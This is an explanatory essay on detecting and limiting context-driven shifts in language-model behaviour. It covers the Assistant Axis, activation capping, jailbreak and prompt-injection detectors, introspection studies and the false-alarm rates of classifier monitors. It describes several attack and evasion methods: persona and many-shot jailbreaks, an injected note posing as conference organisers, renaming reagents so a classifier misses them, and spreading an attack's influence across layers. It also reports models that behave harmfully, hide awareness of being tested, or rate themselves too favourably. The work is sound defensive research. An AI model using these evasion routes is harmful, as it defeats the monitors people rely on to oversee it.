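Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for the assistant and (1, −1) for the other characters. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The assistant's average scores 4.8 and the other characters' average scores −0.2. A new reply at (2, 1) scores 2.0, a little less than halfway from the other characters' average to the assistant's. A reply at (−2, 4) also scores 2.0, although its activations are quite different, because the score measures only position along v.

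*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a single trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up, and finds a direction for it in the model's activations. According to Lu and colleagues, who build on the method, developers can use these *persona vectors* to monitor and steer a model's character and to detect changes caused by fine-tuning. A monitor could use them to track the traits a developer wants to keep fixed.

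### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a more general direction that measures how far a model is from its usual assistant character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, making 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't play it. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining replies, and did the same for 1,200 replies in the model's ordinary manner. The *Assistant Axis* is the ordinary average minus the average of the fully played roles.

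The Assistant Axis might be an artifact of the choice of what to subtract, so principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, was also applied to the role averages. It found a direction close to the Assistant Axis, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the end of this direction but near the middle of most of the other directions the analysis found. The roles had similar positions along the main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The directions were also nearly identical in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, which fits the idea that post-training selects a character from those already learned.

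Steering experiments showed that a model's position on the axis affects its replies and doesn't just correlate with them. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. These prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering the activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful replies. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice.

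### Conversations that drift

Lu and colleagues followed the score through conversations in which three stronger models played users with invented backgrounds. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns and were about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI.

In coding and writing conversations, the score fell slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, in all three models and with each of the simulated users. Ding and colleagues did find a change in the model's manner after programming sessions, but their sessions were far longer, and the change appeared when they asked the model personal questions.

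Low scores went with messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its existence felt like, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the score high.

### The latest message or the whole conversation?

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the latest user message predicts the score of the reply that follows. For each model, they turned 15,000 messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a message's meaning, and used these to predict the scores. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the score (R-squared of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how much the score had changed since the previous reply (R-squared of 0.10).

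This fits poorly with the idea that evidence accumulates steadily. In the factory, the latest reading alone determines the change in the log-odds, while the total depends on every reading so far. If messages worked the same way, the latest one should predict the change in the model's position very well. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation.

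However, noise in the scores could hide accumulation. The table compares the measured figures with three invented cases. In the first, only the latest message matters, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5. In the other two, every message adds to a running total over 15 turns, and the contributions within a conversation have a correlation of 0.7 because people tend to stay on one kind of topic. The third also adds random error to each score, whose variance is 4.5 times that of one message's contribution.

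| Case | R-squared for the position | R-squared for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message matters | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Running total, exact scores | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Running total, noisy scores | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.10 |

The measurements show that the scores don't exactly follow a running total. But a noisy running total fits them about as well as no accumulation. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires testing the same final message after different conversation histories.

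Chen and colleagues, who developed SafeEnd, measured how the activations for a fixed harmful request changed as they added shots to the prompt. They recorded the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the request's activations lay clearly among those of harmless requests after 16 shots, and the results for 2, 4 and 8 shots fell in order between those for 1 and 16.

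The effects of earlier text can therefore accumulate, and the activations can show this before the reply. This is consistent with the result for conversations, because the shots all pushed the same way and the final request never changed, whereas real messages vary and can undo each other's effects. Steep forgetting, as in the coin-toss experiments, would also make the latest message matter most in a varied conversation.

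In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the shift partly reversed. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and Qwen's activation score started far from the usual range for the assistant. The score returned to that range when the user later asked ordinary questions about investing. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns. A monitor would have had to score both the early and later turns to detect the earlier harmful replies and the partial reversal.

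How far the activations move with each added shot could also help forecast compliance. Chen and colleagues describe each shot as adding a small but consistent displacement. If the displacements were equal, going from 8 to 16 shots would move the activations eight times as far as going from 1 to 2. If the effect grew with the square root of the number of shots, as in the earlier examples, the same step would move them only 2.8 times as far. A developer could measure these distances to help choose between the two forecasts, provided that distance in activation space tracks the log-odds of compliance.

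It is less clear what the direction represents, because the harmful requests used to find it are also the requests that the model would normally refuse. The shots may have led the model to represent the request as harmless, or they may have made a refusal less likely while the model still represented the harm. Either change would be useful to a monitor, but they suggest different fixes.

### How well a low score predicts harm

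Most of the Assistant Axis scores average the activations over a reply, so they aren't available until the model has written it. To predict a reply before it was written, Lu and colleagues used the score of the previous reply. The first turn assigned one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions. The second turn asked a harmful question, and the researchers tried 440 of these after each of the 2,750 first turns.

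The further a model's first reply was from the assistant character, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in size. This distance therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies, partly because it doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant. For example, a demon gives more harmful replies than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

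In these tests, harmful replies very rarely followed scores near the assistant end of the axis, so a normal score was more informative than a low one. That may not hold for many-shot jailbreaks, because the forged replies can sound like an ordinary, helpful assistant with no limits. The model might then comply while its score stays near the assistant end. A refusal direction, or a persona vector for a harmful trait, may be better for detecting these jailbreaks.

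A monitor could also predict the position without using activations. The embeddings that did this so well came from a small separate model that read only the user's latest message. A developer might therefore use embeddings to screen messages with little compute, and read the activations when a message looks likely to cause drift.

### Holding the activations in range

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum score τ and changes an activation only when its score is lower:

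$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

In the two-number example, suppose τ is 4. The reply at (2, 1) scores 2.0, so the formula adds 2v and moves it to (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4. An activation that scored 4.5 would not change.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount regardless of context. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this changes the prior, which enough further examples can outweigh. Capping adds as much as is needed to bring the score up to τ, so the context can't push the score below τ at the capped layers. But the context can still move activations in every other direction, some of which may also affect whether the model complies.

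The researchers set τ near the average score of the model's ordinary replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. They reported no capping result for Gemma.

Given the success rates without steering, about a quarter to a third of the persona jailbreaks would still have worked after a 60% cut. The result may be a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks.

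Capping also helped in replays of individual conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening an AI mind and mentioned their family was worried. Qwen originally called this user a pioneer, but the capped version answered more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion. In the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

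The value of τ that works for capping would make a poor alarm threshold. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them score below τ. Capping changes those replies only slightly, but an alarm set at τ would flag every one.

Lu and colleagues caution that they tested no frontier models and no models with reasoning switched on. Their users were simulated, and a single straight line probably can't capture everything about the assistant character.

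### Reading several layers

The shift in activations that Chen and colleagues found could fool a simple detector. If the detector checked the end of the prompt for activations typical of harmful requests, a 16-shot attack would appear harmless just as it started to work. One way to avoid this is to track the prompt's activations through the model's layers.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a jailbreak's activations tend to start near those of openly harmful requests and move among those of harmless ones in later layers. An ordinary prompt's activations stay near those of other harmless prompts throughout. The paper's detector compares each prompt with a fixed set of reference prompts, records how near the harmless ones rank at each layer, and flags prompts whose rankings across the layers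 look unusual.

The part that detects unusual prompts is trained only on harmless ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It resembles Box's check in measuring how surprising a prompt is compared with ordinary ones, and it has the same weakness, since a harmless prompt can also be unusual.

On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. Across ten kinds of attack on that model, it rated a random jailbreak as more unusual than a random harmless prompt 94% of the time on average. Detectors can be less effective against attackers who know how they work. This one caught 85% of such attacks on Vicuna 7B, another small model.

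Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a separate classifier for each layer of eight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The classifiers reliably distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even at early layers. But the jailbreaks came mostly from public collections of prompts that assign a persona or tell the model to ignore its rules, so the early-layer classifiers may have detected only that style of writing, which is present whether or not the attack succeeds.

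They also tried to stop the attacks by skipping any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that existing refusals wouldn't affect the result.

| What the model skipped | Jailbreaks that produced no harmful reply | Harmless prompts with a disrupted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the flagged layers | 78 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
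| Only the attention part of the flagged layers | 61 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

These figures measure a defence as well as a detector, and the first column is generous because it counts broken or repetitive text as a success. There is also no comparison with the same prompts when the model skips nothing, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona or role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that an attack can also escape detection by spreading its influence over many layers, so that none crosses the threshold. Adding up the evidence from all the layers would help detect such attacks, much as CUSUM adds up weak evidence from successive turns.

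Detecting an attempted jailbreak is different from detecting that the attempt has overcome the model's refusal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) comes closer to detecting success. It studies models that accept images as well as text, and measures how far an image pushes the activations along a "jailbreak direction". In the middle and deep layers, the push was larger for attacks that succeeded than for those the model refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs. A monitor for long prompts could similarly compare the activations for the final request with and without the earlier text.

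Some detectors need no training of their own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by looking at which passages activated them. In open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers might use them to quickly build a first monitor for a behaviour with few recorded examples. Detecting harmful text is not enough, however, because harmless facts can also shift a model's character, as details of Hitler's life did in the experiments.

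### Translating activations into words

A score measures movement only along a direction that someone has chosen to look for. Anthropic researchers have tried to avoid this limit by turning activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions.

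The descriptions grew more informative during training on three Claude models, for example by including a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the context. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also showed that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without writing this in its output. In principle, the same method could show which character a long context has suggested. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

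Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift in Anthropic's interpretability research towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that activation monitors have become more urgent, because models may increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors have to depend more on activations as less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, but the UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

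## Can a model notice that its own context has moved it?

Anyone can ask a model whether the conversation has changed it, while few people can read its activations. But the conversation also affects the model's answer. If 200 examples have made compliance likely, the reply to "Would you still refuse?" depends on those examples too, so the model's judgement may have shifted along with its behaviour.

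The check could still work because refusing a request and describing one's own behaviour are different tasks, and a context that changes one doesn't necessarily impair the other. For example, the model that learned facts about Hitler identified itself as Hitler when asked. A developer can also run the check outside the conversation, by giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the same model as a document to read rather than continue.

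### Can a changed model describe the change?

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on the correct answers to reverse the effect. At each stage they scored the models' replies for harm and had the models rate themselves, for instance as good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

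| Stage | Measured harm | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After training on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Across 15 models, including some trained on insecure code, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, so a model can become harmful and still report it. In the last row, however, the self-ratings had almost returned to normal while the two smaller models were still giving harmful replies. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the harm score counts only the worst of ten replies, but a developer who relied on self-ratings could have declared the repair finished too early.

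The change also came from training, not from a prompt. The self-rating may just be part of the new character, since a model playing a villain will describe itself as one. Self-ratings would still be good enough for a monitor if every bad character admitted to being bad, but the assistant in a many-shot jailbreak is usually polite and helpful, and might well rate itself harmless.

Self-descriptions are much less accurate on finer points. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations and twelve model set-ups to measure how often models did certain things in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and asked the models to predict those rates. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact test questions raised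 this to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35.

A model's description of itself therefore seems to be mostly a description of AI assistants in general, but more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test models whose context had changed their behaviour. But if a model's predictions come from general knowledge about assistants, they could easily stay the same when its behaviour changes, so a model saying "I would still refuse" is weak evidence that it would.

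The two studies are compatible. Vaugrante's models had changed a lot, and on many subjects, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about differences between situations. A self-report may reveal a broad change in character but not a weakened refusal on a single topic.

### Words put in a model's mouth

A model could also notice an attack by recognising that it didn't write the replies attributed to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it.

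Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with what it had been about to say.

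This kind of check could expose a forged reply, but it would probably miss the shift that the forgery causes. After enough shots, the model already intends to comply when it reaches the final request, so its reply matches its intention. The check would probably miss a slow change of character in a long conversation for the same reason. Forged replies near the start of a many-shot prompt should be the easiest to recognise, because the model would still have refused at that point.

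G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food but started its reply with text about haggis, and the model reported that someone had supplied the beginning. They then replaced the model's stored computations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. Across five subjects, this reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four cases and 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even after the reply, just before the verdict. The model therefore apparently makes the comparison only when a question calls for it, so monitoring that doesn't include such a question would give no warning.

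Detection also depends on how a monitor asks. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked it about them. By default, the model reported that nothing had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lindsey's version of this test explained the set-up to the model, and Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials.

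*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that a concept had been added but could not reliably identify it, and tended to name common, concrete things instead. A monitor could still use such a report as a sign that something has changed, but shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of what changed.

### Recognising inserted turns

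Whole replies are closer to what an attacker inserts. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, so that a model couldn't spot an inserted reply just because it was harmful. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way under seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

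When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. It was least likely to flag complete earlier turns, the kind used in many-shot jailbreaks. But in another 28% of those cases, it went back to its own preference without flagging the turn as foreign, so watching what a model does can reveal more than asking it.

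A detection rate of 9% might still be useful against a prompt with many forged turns. If a monitor asked about 50 of them separately, and the answers were independent, it would catch at least one 99% of the time. In practice the same writer usually produces all the forged turns, so the model would tend to miss them together. False alarms would also add up. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per turn could easily go unseen in a few hundred tests, but it would flag 22% of genuine 50-turn conversations.

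It is also unclear why the models answer as they do. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 88% of transcripts of an assistant behaving badly as not its own, but Wang and colleagues had no transcripts in which it had behaved that way, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all programming transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful work it had done, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label work as theirs if it had succeeded. Style was a strong cue in the controlled tests, and imitating the model's own replies made detection less likely. An attacker who can sample the target model's replies could imitate them too.

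Of 14 models given an altered conversation to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned unprompted that a turn wasn't theirs, and they rarely did.

### When the report depends on the refusal

A model has another reason to disown inserted text when that text is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin their replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening and let them continue. They then asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average.

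Qwen3-14B performed best, claiming as its own 12.7% of the forced replies and 86.8% of the natural ones. But when asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. A developer who tried only that wording would conclude that these models don't detect tampering.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models. The difference between forced and natural replies shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also reduced it in four of them, so the refusal direction isn't the only thing involved. Two of the Qwen models hardly distinguished forced replies from natural ones when the forced opening was harmless, so they were apparently responding to harm rather than to who wrote the text. The Gemma models did distinguish the two when the opening was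 harmless.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model can lose a disposition and still report the loss. If a many-shot jailbreak weakens the same mechanism that makes a model disown a harmful reply, the model would fail both to refuse and to warn. Nobody seems to have tested this with examples in a prompt. Weakening refusal also doesn't impair every kind of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing refusal directions made a model better at detecting added concepts.

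Training a model to recognise forced replies can also make it easier to force them. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to identify their natural replies as their own and the forced ones as not their own. The models with at least 8 billion parameters improved, but not on the question about tampering. On most of the nine, forced openings succeeded more often after the training, by up to 28.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that training the later answer also changed the weights that produce the original reply.

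### Asking inside the conversation or outside it

A fresh copy of a model avoids one clear bias, the tendency to rate an action too favourably in the conversation where the model took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action both in that original conversation and in a new one where a user presented it. When models rated computer code in a new conversation, working code outscored failing code 99% of the time. When they rated code they had just written, this fell to 89% in the same reply and 92% in a later one, mostly because they rated failing code too generously. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at zero in the original one.

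Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did more reasoning. The bias came from the action appearing in the model's own earlier turns. It was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code, so a developer who tests a monitor on stock examples may miss it. For the same reason, the bias should matter more for value drift, where the model wrote every reply itself, than for a many-shot jailbreak, where the replies are forged, though Khullar and colleagues didn't test long conversations.

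Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight small and medium-sized open models. At every turn, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy or focused it was, from 0 to 9, and they read the same state from its activations. They asked in a copy of the conversation, which kept the question out of later turns but couldn't stop it from affecting its own answer. The question moved the activations by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and activations were clearly related, activations from before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, while activations from after it explained 13.6%.

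The remaining option, which Ding and colleagues used, is to compare the model's answers to a probe question with and without the context. This doesn't require any judgement from the model.

| Design | What it avoids | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model mid-conversation | Losing the model's record of what it had been about to say | The context may have shifted the judgement, and the model is lenient towards its own actions | A short question and answer |
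| Ask a fresh copy about the transcript | Leniency towards its own earlier turns, and the need to stay in character | The transcript may persuade the copy too | Reading the whole transcript again |
| Ask the same probe with and without the context | Any reliance on the model's opinion of itself | No probe may cover the behaviour that changed, and harmless contexts also change answers | Several probes per check, plus ordinary conversations for comparison |

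The probe should be a request that calls for the behaviour, such as a harmful question the model ought to refuse. If the model is instead asked whether it would refuse, and answers from general knowledge about AI assistants, it will give the same answer with and without the context, however far its behaviour has moved. Comparing the two answers does cancel out a model's tendency to understate its faults, if it understates them by the same amount both times.

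A fresh copy of the model still has to read what the attacker wrote. If 256 compliant answers are quoted inside a user's message, they no longer appear as the model's own turns, but they are still in the copy's context. The developer could limit their combined effect by showing the copy a few turns at a time, but the copy would then miss evidence that only matters in combination, such as the harmless facts that together identified Hitler.

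The fresh copy and the paired probe can make up for each other's limitations. A change in the probe's answer shows that a disposition has changed but not why, and the cause might be legitimate, such as a hospital's instructions about its staff. A fresh copy can read the transcript to look for the cause, and it only needs to do this for the few conversations in which the probe's answer changed.

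## How often would an outside monitor be wrong?

Running a fresh copy of the model over every conversation would be expensive, so companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI instead screen traffic with *classifiers*, usually smaller models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A classifier can miss a harmful conversation or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Because nearly all conversations are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

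### Reading the prompt, the reply or both

A classifier that reads the prompt can stop an attack before the model answers, but it has to predict the answer. Running the classifier on the reply alone avoids that prediction and keeps an attacker's examples out of its input, so they can't influence it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier that read the whole prompt and another that scored the reply at every token and cut it off when the score passed a threshold. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may and may not help with, and used language models to turn these rules into training examples for both classifiers. For example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones.

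The researchers then paid outsiders to attack an early version. On a sample of those attacks, a Claude model with only its safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. However, the early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai.

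An improved version brought refusals down to about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, was tested on 5,000 real conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the model alone, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The first figure is probably higher partly because a monitor that covers more subjects has more opportunities for false alarms.

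When separate classifiers judged the prompt and the reply, an attacker could have the model call dangerous reagents "food flavourings", and the reply would look harmless to the classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Paid attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but computation rose by 50%.

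The final version used less computation by screening all traffic with a very lightweight classifier that runs on the model's activations. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the computation required.

Comparing the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, as Cunningham and colleagues do, overstates what the new design achieved. When they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and two intermediate versions refused slightly fewer than the final one. The clearest gain is that the new design needs less compute. The 0.05% also isn't exactly a false-alarm rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. These classifiers are designed to detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would miss a model encouraging a user's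 delusions.

A broader option is to ask the model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes using a short instruction after each reply to have Claude rate the safety of the conversation. This also takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out anything that both missed. The model also gives its rating inside the conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions too leniently.

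### Long conversations and long documents

A classifier that judges one message at a time can miss an attack spread over many messages. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two levels. The lower level summarises each message separately. The upper level looks for patterns across the summaries, such as a user returning to a request the model refused earlier, and can also check individual words. The detector decides before seeing the model's latest reply.

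On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a classifier, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. But the test conversations were short, averaging about nine turns and 2,000 tokens. The detector keeps only the last 24 turns and cuts each one to 256 tokens, so it reads at most 6,144 tokens. If an attacker put a 70,000-token many-shot jailbreak into a single message, the detector would discard more than 99% of it.

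*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer inputs to test *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model has to process. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and the tasks are reviewing papers, screening job applicants, summarising emails and reviewing code. In one attack, the attacker poses as the conference organisers in a note inside a paper and demands a high score. The table shows how nine detectors did on the artificial documents, with ranges across the four tasks.

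| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% to 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23% to 43% | 0% to 21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% to 4% | 37% to 98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13% to 85% |
| DeBERTa, embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |

Results on real documents were similar. Four of the nine detectors flagged either everything or nothing, so they provided no information. PIShield was the most useful, though it missed most of the attacks hidden in emails.

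Document length itself seems to weaken some protections. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. The attack never succeeded when the document was only a paper's abstract, but it succeeded 2% of the time when they added two sections and 78% of the time when they used the full paper.

They also tried splitting documents into pieces and flagging a document if any piece looked suspicious. Smaller pieces meant fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms. Each piece is another chance for a false alarm, and so is each turn that a monitor checks separately.

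A many-shot jailbreak may be easier to detect than a prompt injection, because it fills the prompt, while an injection can be a single sentence. Gradual drift in a conversation with a distressed user may be harder to detect, because no single passage has to look like an attack.

### A million conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt overrides the model's training in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and that a monitor catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the monitor would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 overrides and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

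Adding log-odds, as in the factory inspector example, gives the same answer. The log-odds of an override start at −11.51. A flag is 950 times as likely in an overridden conversation as in a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.001), so it adds ln 950, or 6.86. The total is −4.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9%. The probability is still low after such strong evidence because overrides are so rare.

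The next table applies the measured flag rates to a million conversations. At most ten of the flags in any row could be correct.

| Monitor | Flag rate | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, final version | 0.05% | 500 |
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment | 1% | 10,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, two-level detector | 2.8% | 28,000 |

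The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured different kinds of harm and some counted queries instead of conversations. But they show how misleading a benchmark can be. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, 95.9% of the detector's flags were correct, largely because 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If only 1 in 100,000 conversations were jailbreaks, about 1 in 3,000 flags would be correct.

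Catching more overrides would hardly help, because catching all ten would add only half a correct flag per million conversations and the 1,000 false alarms would remain. For half of its flags to be correct, the example monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, the developer would need about 300,000 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. PIShield raised no false alarms on a few hundred clean documents, but that is far too small a sample to confirm such a rate.

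Using the monitor where overrides are common would help more. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were overridden, the same monitor would give 950 correct flags and 999 false ones. Many-shot jailbreaks with forged turns need the access that programmers have, so a developer could skip that check for ordinary chat users.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after a flag. If the monitor only withholds a reply, it interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000. If an employee spends five minutes on each flag, finding the 9.5 overrides takes about 84 hours. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

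A second flag on the same account may add very little evidence of misuse, because a toxicologist who sets off the monitor once will probably set it off again the next day. Repeated flags would be much stronger evidence if the monitor's mistakes were independent. In that case, with the same prior for the account, flags in two conversations would raise the odds of misuse to about 9 to 1.

### Contexts that legitimately change a model

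Some users would get more false alarms than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers affected refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A monitor that looked for large shifts in behaviour would raise the most false alarms for people with good reasons to change how the model behaves.

A novelist might have the model speak as a murderer for a hundred messages. The model's activations could move far from its usual assistant character, and a text classifier might flag the violence. But a developer can't simply exempt fiction, because in about half of the jailbreaks that Hu and colleagues used for training, the attacker disguised a harmful request as something like fiction, scholarship or journalism.

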